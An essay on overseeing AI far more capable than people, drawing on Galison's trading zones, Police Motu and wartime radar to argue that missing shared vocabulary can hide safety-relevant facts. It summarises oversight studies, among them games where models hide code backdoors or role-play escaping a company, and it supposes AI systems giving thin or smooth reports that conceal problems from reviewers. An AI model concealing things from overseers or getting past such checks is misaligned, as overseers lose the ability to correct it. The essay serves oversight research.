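# Shared languages for overseeing AI systems far more capable than people

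## Why overseeing a more capable AI raises a problem of vocabulary

To oversee an AI system, people must check what it does or proposes well enough to correct or stop it. Much of that checking is done in words. An overseer reads a summary, asks about a doubtful step, reads the answer and decides. As AI systems come to know more than their overseers, the two may lack shared words for some of what matters to the decision. Historians and sociologists of science have studied a similar difficulty among people, such as physicists and engineers who had to work together without understanding each other's work and built small makeshift languages to do so. Few people have asked whether those findings apply to AI.

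Suppose a company uses an AI agent for safety research, and the agent proposes a change to how the company trains its next model. Across several thousand small experiments, the agent has found a pattern in the models' internal activity that predicts later bad behavior better than any of the company's tests. Researchers have no name for this pattern. The nearest English word is "stability", so the agent reports that the change improves stability. A reviewer reruns the standard tests, and the model passes. She asks whether it stays stable on unusual inputs and gets a true answer about stability in the ordinary sense. She needs to ask about the pattern, but she has no word for it, so she approves the change.

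That case is invented, but a published paper describes a related one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that safety research done by AI agents could pass extensive human checks, strongly indicate that a next-generation model is safe, and still be catastrophically wrong. The paper attributes this risk to fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, such as weighing a body of correlated evidence, and doesn't focus on vocabulary.

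The capability gap is the difference between what an AI system can do or understand in some domain and what its overseers can. Safety-relevant content is information that would change an overseer's decision to allow, correct or stop something. The reviewer can therefore safely miss nearly everything the agent learned from its experiments, as long as she gets the part that would make her refuse. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes oversight as a state of understanding plus an act of control. Vocabulary concerns the understanding. The paper also defines a separate "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. That gap can open even when reviewers are fully capable, if a company doesn't use them in order to save money.

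### How oversight fares as the gap grows

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on it. They set language models against each other in games where one player, the Houdini, tries to get something past the other, the Guard, who is typically the weaker model. From the win rates of all the pairings they gave each model two Elo ratings, one per role. Elo ratings come from chess. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

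$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

so a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. The team then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat while a model is too weak to play at all, then rises in a straight line, then goes flat again once extra ability stops helping.

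Their main figures concern a chain. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target. Every link must hold, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each link, and the team chose the number of links that made this product largest. For a target 400 points of general ability above the first overseer, they estimated:

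| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one killer hidden among them, by discussion and vote | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side from the transcript of a three-round debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program that passes its ordinary tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a role-played AI from escaping a fictional company within five turns | 9.4% |

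A judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, so debate is not the exception it appears to be. Success rates generally fall further as the AI being overseen gets stronger.

These numbers are read off fitted curves. The models were prompted to misbehave, they date from early 2025 or before, and no humans acted as overseers. In the code game, stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Once a backdoor worked, they were no better than weak models at getting it past the Guard. The study is decent evidence that oversight weakens as the capability gap grows, but it doesn't show why, because its design can't distinguish a Guard that lacks the right concepts from one that reasons badly with the concepts it has. An older result is more closely related to language. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Saunders and colleagues found that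 larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but are also better critics.

The evidence is thinner for human overseers. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people supervising coding agents. When they missed a defect, they had usually run tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed it. Their confidence stayed level across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied substantially. They failed much as the invented reviewer did, but the study did not vary the capability gap, so it cannot show what effect a wider gap would have.

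*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person deciding whether to accept a model's answer as a verifier with two error rates: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If the reviewer has no word for what she needs to check, the first rate would presumably rise, because she could carry out her check correctly but be checking something else. Fluent language can make this worse. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a tired overseer may accept an agent's reasons as long as they read smoothly, and a company that trains on such approvals may end up rewarding confident summaries that are easy to skim.

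Formal protocols for scalable oversight have made progress in limited settings, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using one in production.

### Whether everything can be translated

If part of the trouble is missing words, it matters whether somebody could always supply them. Philosophers argued about this for decades, using scientific theories as their example. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, held that rival theories are incommensurable. In his view, words like "force" and "mass" survive a revolution but apply to nature differently afterwards, and no neutral vocabulary exists for comparing the old and new theories point by point. A Newtonian therefore cannot say everything in Einstein's terms without gaps. *Trading with the Enemy*, by the historian of physics Peter Galison, contrasts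 Kuhn's denial that there is even one translation with W. V. O. Quine's view that more than one would always fit.

Quine's view may be the more awkward one for an overseer, although he was not writing about machines. If several English translations of a system's reasons fit everything it does, they could still support different conclusions about whether she should approve.

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against the extreme form of Kuhn's claim, that a language could be completely untranslatable into ours. If we could translate nothing a creature said, it is hard to see what would show that its noises were language at all. To treat them as speech, we must attribute beliefs and intentions to the creature, and it is hard to attribute finely distinguished beliefs to anyone whose words we cannot translate. Davidson conceded that this link between attributing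 beliefs and translating speech needed more explanation. He also pointed out that Kuhn describes how things stood before a scientific revolution in the language we use after it.

Davidson considered one way round the argument. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnian was translating anything. The Saturnian might tell us so, but then we would have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian. Davidson meant this as grounds for dismissing the example. It reads like a practical worry when set beside the chains of overseers in Engels and colleagues, though neither work draws the connection. The people at the bottom of such a chain deal only with its first link, and their trust in everything above depends on having understood that link.

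Another of Davidson's examples is even closer to the reviewer's position. A Minister of Scientific Language orders people to stop talking about feelings and thoughts and to talk about physiological states instead. Even when they obey, the minister cannot tell whether the new phrases play the role of the old concepts, because people's words alone don't show which concepts they are using. An AI system trained on human text writes in human words, but by Davidson's reasoning this doesn't prove that it uses "stability" as the reviewer does.

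Davidson concluded that the idea of alternative conceptual schemes makes no good sense, but *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that he equivocates in moving from "no untranslatable languages" to "no alternative schemes". Overseeing AI doesn't require settling that dispute, because the danger is partial rather than total failure of translation. AI systems already explain a great deal in plain English. The danger is that most of what a system could report can be translated, but a little can't, and some of that is relevant to safety. How much the concepts of machines and people differ is an empirical question.

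### Coordination without full translation

Galison saw twentieth-century physics as three partly independent groups, theorists, experimenters and instrument makers, each with its own journals, meetings and standards of proof. By Kuhn's criteria, these groups should have been talking past each other. Galison's earlier essay *Trading Zone* tests this on one of Kuhn's own examples, the meaning of "mass". Early in the century, Abraham, Lorentz, Poincaré and Einstein held different theories of the electron's mass. Abraham and Lorentz thought it came entirely from the electron's own electromagnetic field, while Einstein had given up trying to build on any such foundation. Yet when Kaufmann and Bucherer measured the mass of fast electrons using electric and magnetic fields, all four accepted that the results were relevant to their theories. When Kaufmann's results went against his theory, Lorentz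 said he was "at the end of my Latin". Einstein doubted how well Kaufmann had done the experiment but never disputed its relevance.

On Galison's account, the people in this story coordinated locally around photographic plates and copper tubes, without translating, while their theories diverged outside the laboratory. He compares this to a swap in which I hand you a salt shaker and you hand me a statuette. The statuette may be a religious object to me and an ornament to you, but we only need to agree that the two can be exchanged. Galison uses the term "trading zone" for a setting where groups with different methods and meanings coordinate in this way.

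Trade of this kind often produces a contact language, which arises between groups that have no language in common. The simplest form is a jargon, a few terms that both sides use. A pidgin is a reduced language that combines parts of at least two others and has no native speakers. If it becomes rich enough for children to grow up speaking it, linguists call it a creole. Galison counts biochemistry as a scientific creole, since students can now grow up in it. Contact languages don't always develop from one stage to the next, and some Korean-English pidgins of the Korean War disappeared when the fighting ended. Galison also includes diagrams, computer code and formal notation, because they too have rules for combining their parts. "Interlanguage" is the general word for any such partial language between two groups, though it means something else in the study of second-language learners.

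Out-talk is the simplified, rule-like way specialists speak to outsiders. When physicists at the Large Hadron Collider talked to the engineers they worked with on a detector, they left out the hypothetical particles they were looking for and discussed gases, circuit failures and radiation damage.

Interlanguages are only one solution. In *Trading zones revisited*, Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017) accept that Galison's account suits biochemistry, but they also describe arrangements in which the groups stay apart and share only a fraction of their worlds. For instance, one group may learn to speak the language of the other's specialism without practising it.

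Groups can also share an object without developing a language around it. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied a zoology museum at Berkeley whose first director, Joseph Grinnell, depended on amateur collectors, a wealthy patron and university administrators. These people cooperated around "boundary objects", including animal species and the terrain of California. A boundary object is loose enough for each group to use in its own way but firm enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. Galison distinguishes shared languages from boundary objects by whether their parts combine. Speakers of a pidgin can combine its words by rules into new sentences, whereas museum specimens have no grammar, even when a single collection serves several professions. People often use the term "boundary object" more loosely, and Star's later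 article *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* complains that much of the literature kept the flexible meaning and neglected the rest of the model.

This distinction matters for oversight, though Galison does not draw that conclusion. A benchmark score makes a good boundary object because an engineer can read it as a progress report and a regulator can read it as a threshold for release. But neither can use the score to ask the system a follow-up question, because asking questions requires words that can be combined.

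Galison also retells a case from the anthropologist Michael Taussig, set in the southern Cauca valley of Colombia. Some peasants there would hide a peso note in the hand during a child's baptism, believing that the blessing fell on the note. Once spent, the note was supposed to return to its owner and bring other notes with it, usually from the pocket of whoever had accepted it. When a peasant buys eggs with such a note in a landowner's shop, the sale goes smoothly even though the shopkeeper doesn't know what the buyer expects the note to do, which is the fact he would most want to hear. Galison tells the story to show how little agreement exchange requires. An overseer could take it as a warning, because her test is stricter than a trader's. Even if the work gets done, the exchange fails her test if it left out something that would have changed her decision.

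In AI safety, people have so far mostly applied the trading-zone idea to cooperation among human research communities. The online post *Building big science from the bottom up*, for example, describes a hypothetical large trading zone for AI safety research, with a common mission such as creating safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) as its boundary object. The idea fits less neatly when extended to an overseer and the AI system she oversees. Galison's theorists and experimenters each knew things the other did not, and each could judge much of what they received. When the AI system is far more capable than its overseer, perhaps only the system can identify what their common language lacks.

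We can therefore ask three questions about any such language, whether the parties are islanders trading pots, physicists building radar or grandmasters studying a chess program: how they made it, what it left out, and who could have noticed the omission.

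## Trade languages that one side simplified for outsiders

Galison took the idea of an exchange language from Dutton's *Police Motu* (1985), which traces the history of a pidgin in what is now Papua New Guinea up to its use on the radio and in everyday life. The Motu live on the south coast around Port Moresby, and the colonial police spread a form of their language across the territory. The case matters for oversight because the Motu seem to have spoken a simplified version of their language to outsiders, at least one of whom apparently mistook it for the full language.

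### From the pot trade to the police

Food ran short around Port Moresby each year when the rains fell off, so the Motu sailed some 200 miles west to the Gulf of Papua to trade clay pots, shell ornaments and stone axes for sago and canoe logs. They called this voyage the *hiri*. Galison, drawing on the linguist William Foley, writes that the Motu simplified their own language for their trading partners. Foley guessed that the simplified form was not yet a separate language at this stage.

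Dutton and Brown (1977), in *The Language Itself*, found only one early word list of the *hiri* trading language, published in 1910. About 87% of its 182 items came from Elema or related languages, which the Gulf partners spoke, and 13% from Motu. So the Motu were not just speaking a simplified Motu on their best-known voyages. They probably did speak one with nearer groups, whose languages were closely related to their own, but nobody wrote it down.

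Missionaries settled among the Motu in 1874, and the colonial government followed ten years later. The police force of the early 1890s began with a dozen Solomon Islanders, two Fijians and eight Papuans, seven of whom came from the Kiwai area far to the west. Its official language was English, but men with no other language in common used Motu, and their superiors failed to suppress it. By 1907 one official complained of a "dog Motu" that native speakers could hardly understand. Policemen and discharged prisoners spread it around the country. According to Galison, many of the prisoners had high standing in their villages, which gave the language prestige when they brought it home. In the 1966 census, about 110,000 people said they spoke it.

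Linguists have disagreed about where the police got the language. Dutton and Brown thought the police had probably taken over the *hiri* trading language and replaced most of its words with Motu ones. Dutton later suggested a pidgin built partly on the Pidgin English that the first recruits already knew. The language is now called Hiri Motu, which misleadingly suggests that the voyagers spoke it.

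### The missionary's Motu

W. G. Lawes of the London Missionary Society was among the first Europeans to try to learn Motu. According to Dutton and Brown, who cite a 1970 account by Percy Chatterton, the villagers did not want to teach Lawes their true language, so they taught him a simplified one. His son Frank learned true Motu from the village boys he played with and eventually pointed out the deception.

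Chatterton was writing nearly a century after the event. Taylor (1978), in *Evidence of a Pidgin Motu in the Earliest Written Motu Materials*, checked the story against Lawes's own writings. The journals and letters Taylor saw contained no clear statement on the matter. But in a school book of 1877 and a translation of Mark's gospel of 1882, verbs lack the prefixes that show who is acting, and "not" usually follows the verb, as it does in Police Motu. Such forms became rarer through the 1880s. In 1896 Lawes finally described some of them as "pidgin" Motuan and noted that the Motu used them only with foreigners.

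Lawes published the first edition of *Grammar and Vocabulary of Language Spoken by Motu Tribe (New Guinea)* in 1885 as a help to officials who needed to address people in their own language. He had lived among the Motu for seven years by then. The grammar was "almost entirely rewritten" for the 1896 edition, according to its preface.

The books therefore confirm that Lawes learned a mixture of Motu and pidgin and went on printing it for years, but not that anyone set out to deceive him. Taylor doubts that the Motu made a special version for Lawes. Taylor thinks they spoke to him in a pidgin they already used with outsiders, while he picked up some true Motu by listening to them talk to each other. *More on simplified Motu* (Dutton, 1986) similarly argues that the simplified form was "foreigner talk", the reduced speech people use with outsiders. The evidence for Frank's part in the story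 comes from the later reports.

Jonas Michaelius, a minister on Manhattan, had suspected something similar two and a half centuries earlier. He wrote home in August 1628, four months after landing, in a letter that *Narrative of New Netherland* (Jameson, 1909) reprints in English. Many colonists told him the local language was easy, but he thought they had learned only enough to trade, and that they did nearly as much of their trading with thumb and fingers as with words. He believed the local people were trying to conceal their language. He wrote that they spoke to the Dutch in half sentences and shortened words, and told them that understanding daily trade was enough.

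People around Manhattan spoke Munsee, according to the New Netherland Institute's *The Dutch Among the Natives*. Munsee is one of the Delaware languages, and linguists call the trade speech of the wider region Pidgin Delaware. Michaelius was hostile to the local people and called them "stupid as garden poles", and his talk of concealment is an impression. But he also reported that even the colonists who got along best in trade were bewildered when they heard the local people talking among themselves, and that observation doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

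### What the simplified version leaves out

When people reduce a language to a pidgin, Galison explains, they cut its vocabulary, drop subordinate clauses and fix the word order. They also strip away inflection, the changes in a word's form that mark such things as tense and number, and they simplify the sounds. The comparison by Dutton and Brown shows what this did to Motu:

| What Motu distinguishes | What happens in Police Motu |
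|---|---|
| Past, present and future, always marked | *Lau itaia* can mean "I see it", "I saw it" or "I'll see it" unless the speaker adds a word |
| "To bury" and "to pray to", which begin with different sounds | *Guria* means both |
| "Woman" and "women", by which syllable carries the stress | *Hahine* means both |
| "My" for a house, for food and for a spouse | One construction generally covers all three |

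A speaker of Police Motu can restore many of these distinctions with extra words, and can talk around a missing technical term. But the grammar no longer requires this, and a listener has to know that a distinction exists before asking about it. An English speaker would soon notice the lack of tense, because English has it, but would have less reason to miss the different forms of "my". *The Changing Pidgin Languages of the Pacific* observes that pidgins look to their users very much like their first languages, which would make such gaps even harder to notice.

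Lawes's progress only partly fits this idea. He and his colleague James Chalmers were generally using true Motu future forms by 1883, but they did not consistently use the true possessive forms until 1891. However, Lawes did not record the separate Motu words for "this" and "these" until 1896, even though English makes the same distinction.

Physicists sometimes label their out-talk, the simplified language they use with outsiders. In the 1960s the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell planned one book on quantum field theory and ended up writing two. The volume for experimentalists gives rules for calculation and omits most of the underlying theory. In it they assume, for example, that electrons obey the Pauli exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons from sharing a state, while in the volume for theorists they prove this under stated conditions. The symbol ψ stands for the wave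 function of a single particle in the experimentalists' volume, but in the theorists' volume it stands for an operator at each point in space and time that can create or destroy particles.

Galison insists that the experimentalists' volume is not inferior, since some of its calculations are more elaborate than the theorists' proofs. For an overseer, it matters more that its readers knew the other volume existed, so an experimentalist who wondered what she was missing could consult it. Lawes at first had no hint that a fuller version of the language existed.

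### Why successful trade gives no warning

Traders only test the parts of a language that they use. Somebody will notice if a buyer confuses the words for "pot" and "axe" when the goods change hands, but the sale goes through even if her version of the language has no way to explain a religious duty. The Motu themselves had a limited version like this on the *hiri*. Chalmers reported in 1895 that both sides understood their trading language well, but when he tried to translate two hymns, he found that the Motu "do not know a word of the true Elema dialect".

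Being understood can also mislead a learner. In 1877 Lawes preached to a large audience at Hood Point, 60 miles east of Port Moresby, in what he called the Port Moresby dialect, and noted that they understood it "pretty well". Taylor thinks the Motu that such people understood was most likely the pidgin. If so, the audience's response gave Lawes a reason to trust what he had learned, but it showed only that other outsiders knew it too.

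Both missionaries could get better evidence from conversation that was not meant for them. They also wanted to do more than trade, and Michaelius remarked that the signs and scraps of speech used for trade were not enough for religion. None of these writers discusses AI, but the same reasoning suggests that a long run of successful tasks can tell an overseer little about which words a shared language lacks. She might learn more from what a system writes when it is not addressing her, or from using their shared terms on a task the terms were not designed for.

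It would also help her to know why the language is so limited. Galison writes that a dominant but smaller group may withhold its full language to preserve its identity, or because it believes that its social inferiors could never learn anything so complex. Chatterton's account of the Motu fits the first reason. Even in the 1920s, he met old men who insisted on speaking the simplified language to him. Taylor adds another reason, that a pidgin was convenient for people who traded with speakers of many languages.

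The learner hears much the same reduced speech in each case. An AI system might likewise give a thin report because it is hiding something, or because its training rewarded reports that people could follow quickly. Asking for more detail may fix a report that is merely oversimplified, but it won't do much about concealment. The reporter may also gain from staying vague, a possibility that economists have modelled formally.

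### When power is unequal

In 2007 Collins, Evans and Gorman sorted trading zones into four kinds, according to whether the parties cooperate or one coerces the other, and whether they end up with one culture or remain several. Their scheme therefore covers exchanges like these, even though one side had a police force.

| | Ending in one culture | Remaining several cultures |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | Interlanguage, as in biochemistry | Fractionated, as in the Berkeley zoology museum |
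| **Coerced** | Subversive, where one side's culture displaces the other's | Enforced, as with galley slaves |

Police Motu's history fits more than one category. The early pot trade was cooperative, and each group kept its own language. Colonial policing was coercive, but the local languages survived it too. After a local movement in the 1950s, Police Motu almost became the everyday language of the Purari delta.

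Galison also considers the extreme case, in which one group is so much more powerful that the other contributes essentially nothing. He imagines a laboratory set up like a colonial outpost that refuses all local materials, machinery and staff. He doubts that such an absolute gap could exist, since even slaveholding cultures were dramatically reshaped by the people they enslaved. In less extreme cases both sides contribute, and some linguists argue that the weaker side often supplies the grammar and the stronger side the words.

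Galison's outpost has both authority, the power to decide what happens, and competence, the ability to do the work. Colonial governments usually claimed both. In AI oversight, people may have the authority while the system has the competence. They can reject a proposal, retrain the system or switch it off, but the system understands the proposal better than they do. The Motu case is a smaller example of this split. The old men who would not speak true Motu to Chatterton lived under colonial rule, but the government's authority over their village did not give outsiders command of their language.

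When the overseers have the authority and the system has the competence, Galison's limit could come about in two ways. The overseers might insist that every report use terms they already understand. The system could then add nothing to the language, and the agent in the earlier invented example would have to keep calling its discovery "stability". Or the system might supply all the terms, and the overseers would be approving sentences whose meaning they could not check. Today's language models are at neither extreme, since they learned their words from human writing.

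The colonial police show that people with authority can make a contact language grow. They needed it for more than trade, and over time it gained words for the government, stores, trucks and aeroplanes. The colonists had brought these things with them and knew they needed to talk about them. An overseer could likewise have a language extended to cover whatever she already knows to ask about, but she can't ask for a word for something she hasn't noticed.

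## How physicists and engineers built a common language for radar

The Motu already had a full language and spoke a reduced form of it to outsiders. When physicists and engineers worked together on radar during the Second World War, neither group had a working language for the job, so they made one. They also left books in which they openly state what the new language omits.

### Room 4-133

MIT's Radiation Laboratory began in late 1940, after a British invention made it possible to produce microwaves of the right frequency for radar. People at the time thought the word "radiation" would not suggest secret work, according to *My Years with Julian Schwinger* (2018). By the end of October a core group had moved into room 4-133. Galison shows that the seating followed the layout of a radar set, with separate areas for the modulator, which supplies pulses of power; the magnetron, which turns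 the pulses into microwaves; the antenna; the receiver; and the display. People sat by component, whatever their profession. William Hall, an electrical engineer who had recorded sound for Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer, shared the display corner with Ernest Pollard, a physicist from Yale.

An experimental physicist named White explained the advantage in a proposal for organising the laboratory. He wrote that seminars seldom went into enough detail to mean much, and that written reports were "either too detailed or simply unread". He thought new circuits spread faster when people worked in the same group. This was one participant's untested opinion, but his complaint about reports is easy to believe, because the writer of a report has to guess what readers don't know, whereas a colleague at the next desk can answer their questions.

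Theoretical physicists had no desks at the laboratory at first and came only as consultants. The laboratory eventually employed 3,900 people, and theorists became central to creating its shared language.

### Replacing fields with circuits

Ordinary circuit theory works when the waves are much longer than the components they pass through. An engineer can then treat a resistor or capacitor as a single point with one voltage across it and one current through it. Radar microwaves were about as long as the components, so energy radiated away from the wires and resistors, and the engineers' formulas failed. The physicists had Maxwell's equations, which describe electric and magnetic fields at any wavelength. But solving them for real equipment was so complicated that the physicists' methods failed too, according to *What can particle physicists count on?* (Galison, 1999).

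Much of the difficulty lay in waveguides, the hollow metal pipes that carry microwaves around a radar set. A straight pipe is manageable, but real pipes bend, branch and have posts in them. Julian Schwinger, a theorist who joined in 1943, and his group had to produce a general account that others could use. He began as a physicist would, by deriving rules from Maxwell's equations. As he absorbed the engineers' way of working, he turned to one of their old techniques, the equivalent circuit. Engineers were used to treating a loudspeaker, for instance, as a set of electrical components that reproduced its electrical behavior, and ignoring its moving parts.

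*Waveguide Handbook* (Marcuvitz, 1951) explains how to do the same for a waveguide. If a pipe has a metal post in it, the fields near the post are a complicated mixture of patterns, which physicists call modes. In most practical pipes only one mode can travel, and the rest die away within a short distance. The first step is to choose a plane across the pipe on each side of the post, far enough away that only the travelling mode remains.

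At each plane, one number gives the strength of the electric field across the pipe and another gives the strength of the magnetic field. Marcuvitz calls these numbers a voltage $V$ and a current $I$, although the pipe contains no wires and the exact definitions are partly a matter of choice. The field equations are linear, so doubling both currents doubles both voltages. The post can therefore only relate them in this way:

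$$V_1 = Z_{11}I_1 + Z_{12}I_2$$
$$V_2 = Z_{12}I_1 + Z_{22}I_2$$

Three numbers, the impedances $Z_{11}$, $Z_{12}$ and $Z_{22}$, describe everything the post does to waves of a given frequency that arrive from a distance. If the post is symmetrical, $Z_{11}$ equals $Z_{22}$, so two numbers are enough. Someone still has to find these values by solving the field equations or measuring the waves in the pipe.

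The last step is to draw three ordinary circuit components in the shape of a T. The two arms have impedances $Z_{11}-Z_{12}$ and $Z_{22}-Z_{12}$, and the stem has impedance $Z_{12}$. This circuit obeys the same two equations as the post. An engineer can connect it to the circuits for the rest of the equipment and use algebra to work out how power flows, without going back to Maxwell's equations.

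Marcuvitz states that the circuit gives the fields almost everywhere, but not in detail close to the post. Other circuits also fit, since moving the planes or redefining the voltages produces a different one, and he knew of no general rule for choosing the best. Quine made a similar claim about translations. A coil in the drawing may therefore be only a feature of the notation, with no counterpart in the pipe, so an engineer could not rely on it to learn about the inside of the post.

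Galison insists that none of this was translation. Schwinger's glossary matched newly calculated quantities with newly built hardware, and neither had been part of the theorists' or the radio engineers' earlier practice. The work also needed people who could deal with both theorists and engineers. Marcuvitz, an electrical engineer, showed the theorists how to put their solutions in engineering terms and directed the measurements that tested them, according to the biographical article *Nathan Marcuvitz*. Written accounts became more useful once the language existed. Towards the end of the war, Schwinger lectured on his research to other laboratory workers, and David Saxon transcribed many of the lectures so they could be copied.

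### An exact equivalent that misses the heat

A simpler example, from standard circuit theory rather than the laboratory, shows what can be lost. A closed box contains a 10 V source connected across two 1 kΩ resistors in series. One terminal comes out from the point between the resistors and another from the negative side of the source.

With nothing attached, the resistors divide the voltage equally, leaving 5 V across the terminals. If a wire joins the terminals, current bypasses the lower resistor, and the source drives 10 mA through the upper one. A 5 V source in series with a single 500 Ω resistor (5 V ÷ 10 mA) gives the same two results. By Thévenin's theorem, two boxes of this kind that match in these two tests will match whatever is attached to them. With a 500 Ω load, for example, both deliver 2.5 V and 5 mA.

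But the boxes don't give off the same heat. With nothing attached, the original circuit still pushes current through its own resistors and gives off

$$\frac{(10\ \text{V})^2}{2000\ \Omega} = 50\ \text{mW}$$

With no load connected, no current flows in the equivalent, so it gives off no heat. When a load draws a current $I$, the equivalent gives off $500\ \Omega \times I^2$, and the original always gives off 50 mW more. With a 1,000 V source instead of 10 V, the difference would be 500 W, about as much as a small electric heater.

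The equivalent is exact for its purpose, but it leaves out what someone worried about overheating needs to know. It can also mislead her, because it contains a resistor whose heat she can calculate with the ordinary formula. With nothing attached, the formula gives zero, which is correct for the equivalent but wrong for the box. The reviewer in the earlier invented example had the same problem when she asked about stability.

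Measuring voltage and current at the terminals would not reveal the mistake, but a thermometer or a look inside would. At the Radiation Laboratory, theorists could return to the field equations, and experimenters had the hardware in front of them. They could find out if strong fields near a post made the air spark, even though the T circuit does not describe those fields. The overseer of a very capable AI system may be able to check only its inputs and outputs, which correspond to the terminals.

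### Whose words and whose grammar

Linguists describe a pattern in languages shared by unequal groups, in which the stronger group supplies the words and the weaker group supplies the grammar. Galison suspects that radar also fits this pattern. Physicists from the most powerful universities controlled the programme, and radio engineers had much less prestige. In his account, the physicists supplied the terms and the engineers supplied the strategies for calculating with them.

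Marcuvitz's handbook only loosely fits Galison's idea that the stronger group supplies the words of a shared language. Many of the handbook's basic words, such as "voltage", "impedance" and "network", came from electrical engineering. The idea works better if "words" means the things under discussion, because the fields and modes came from the physicists. Galison allows this reading when he says that the stronger group supplies "lexical or referential structure".

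In AI oversight it isn't obvious which side is stronger, because people may have the authority while the system has the competence. The overseers might supply the words and the system combine them by its own rules, which would make its reports look more familiar than they are. "Voltage" was also a familiar word with a new use, but Marcuvitz defined it for his readers, and the invented reviewer had no such definition of "stability".

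Two of Galison's critics give reasons for caution about the whole comparison. In the same symposium, the historian Jeff Hughes called the pidgin metaphor overstretched. The philosopher Alan Chalmers pointed out that trading communities, as Galison describes them, have no common aim, and doubted that Galison would want to say this of the groups in particle physics. Chalmers's point seems even stronger for radar, because everyone at the laboratory wanted the sets to work. Neither side therefore had much reason to hide a fault from the other, but an overseer cannot assume the same of an AI system.

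The engineers' methods also changed how the physicists worked. Before the war, theorists working on quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons, could calculate little beyond first approximations. Better ones required accounting for processes at arbitrarily high energies that nobody could follow in detail. According to Galison, Schwinger treated this problem in 1947 much as he had treated the post in the pipe. He kept the quantities that experiments measure, such as the electron's magnetism, and put the unneeded high-energy details into a few parameters. This method, called renormalization, yields finite and very precise predictions.

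Schwinger himself later drew the connection, writing that waveguides had shown him the value of isolating whatever is "not probed under the given experimental circumstances". Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who did similar radar work in Japan, also said it had mattered to his quantum electrodynamics. Radar was probably not the only influence. According to *Julian Schwinger*, ideas of mass renormalization already appeared in Schwinger's classical, pre-quantum work, and during the war he also developed a theory of the radiation that electrons give off in accelerators.

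Paul Dirac, a leading theorist, resisted renormalization until he died, but most physicists accepted it. For them, ignoring details that no experiment could reach was good discipline. The same habit could be bad for someone overseeing an AI system, because if she judged the system only by what her tests measured, she might stop asking about anything else.

Galison also suggests that the radar language may have lasted because more than two groups shared it. When three or more languages meet, no single group can easily absorb the pidgin back into its own. He credits this conjecture to the linguist Peter Mühlhäusler and calls it frankly speculative. The wartime laboratories brought together theorists, experimenters, instrument makers, and electronic and mechanical engineers. After the war their shared techniques became courses, and students could train in microwave electronics without belonging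 to either field theory or traditional radio engineering. Police Motu also fits the conjecture, since men with many first languages used it.

But Galison's example of a scientific creole, biochemistry, formed from two fields, so a third group can't be necessary. He also doesn't compare the Radiation Laboratory with a similar project that had only two groups. If the conjecture is right, a language shared by only one AI system and one team of overseers might drift back into ordinary English, or into the system's own usage, more easily than a language that outside auditors also had to use.

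### A rulebook for experimenters

Authors who write for outsiders can at least tell them what they have left out. In its preface, *Principles of Microwave Circuits*, a companion to Marcuvitz's handbook, tells readers that it explains equivalent circuits but omits the field solutions behind them, and directs them to the handbook for the results.

Bjorken and Drell's pair of textbooks divides quantum field theory in a similar way. They hoped that the experimenters' volume, *Relativistic Quantum Mechanics* (1964), would put its methods "into the bag of tricks of a much larger community". Its rules tell a reader how to turn a Feynman diagram, a sketch of particles meeting and parting, into a formula. For example, each internal line that stands for a meson without spin, with mass $\mu$ and momentum $q$, contributes a factor

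$$\frac{i}{q^2 - \mu^2 + i\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. To find how likely a collision is to have a certain result, the experimenter draws the relevant diagrams, assembles the factors and integrates. She doesn't need to know where the rule comes from.

Galison lists what the experimenters' volume leaves out or plays down:

- exceptional cases and mathematical difficulties
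- proofs, including the proof that calculations in quantum electrodynamics stay finite at every level of accuracy
- links between different parts of the theory
- the larger framework that justifies the rules.

Someone checking for danger could do without much of this. She may not care how elegantly a rule follows from deeper principles, as long as it holds in the case she is judging, but she would need to know the exceptional cases. Galison compares simplified procedures to flying lessons, in which the instructor makes every landing the same at first and introduces short and soft fields later. A pilot who never had the later lessons might fly safely for years before having to land on such a field.

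Proofs matter to a reader of the experimenters' volume when they show the limits of a rule. Only the theorists' volume contains the proof of the Pauli exclusion principle, which depends on several conditions, including that the theory respects special relativity. The experimenters' volume gives the rule correctly but omits the conditions, so a reader who met a case where one of them failed would have no warning that the rule might fail too.

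The missing links between results could be the hardest omission to notice, because two results that rest on the same assumption can look like independent facts when they appear as separate rules. An overseer might count ten reassuring findings about an AI system as ten pieces of evidence, even though a single mistaken assumption would undo them all. Neither Galison nor the textbooks discuss this danger, but it resembles the problem of weighing correlated evidence, which makes automated safety research hard to check.

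Galison defends out-talk in general, not just this volume, as "supple and effective in its domain". The phrase fits both the circuits and the rulebook. A radar engineer would have gained little by solving Maxwell's equations again for every bend in a pipe. Bjorken and Drell suggested that the diagram rules might outlast the field theory they were derived from.

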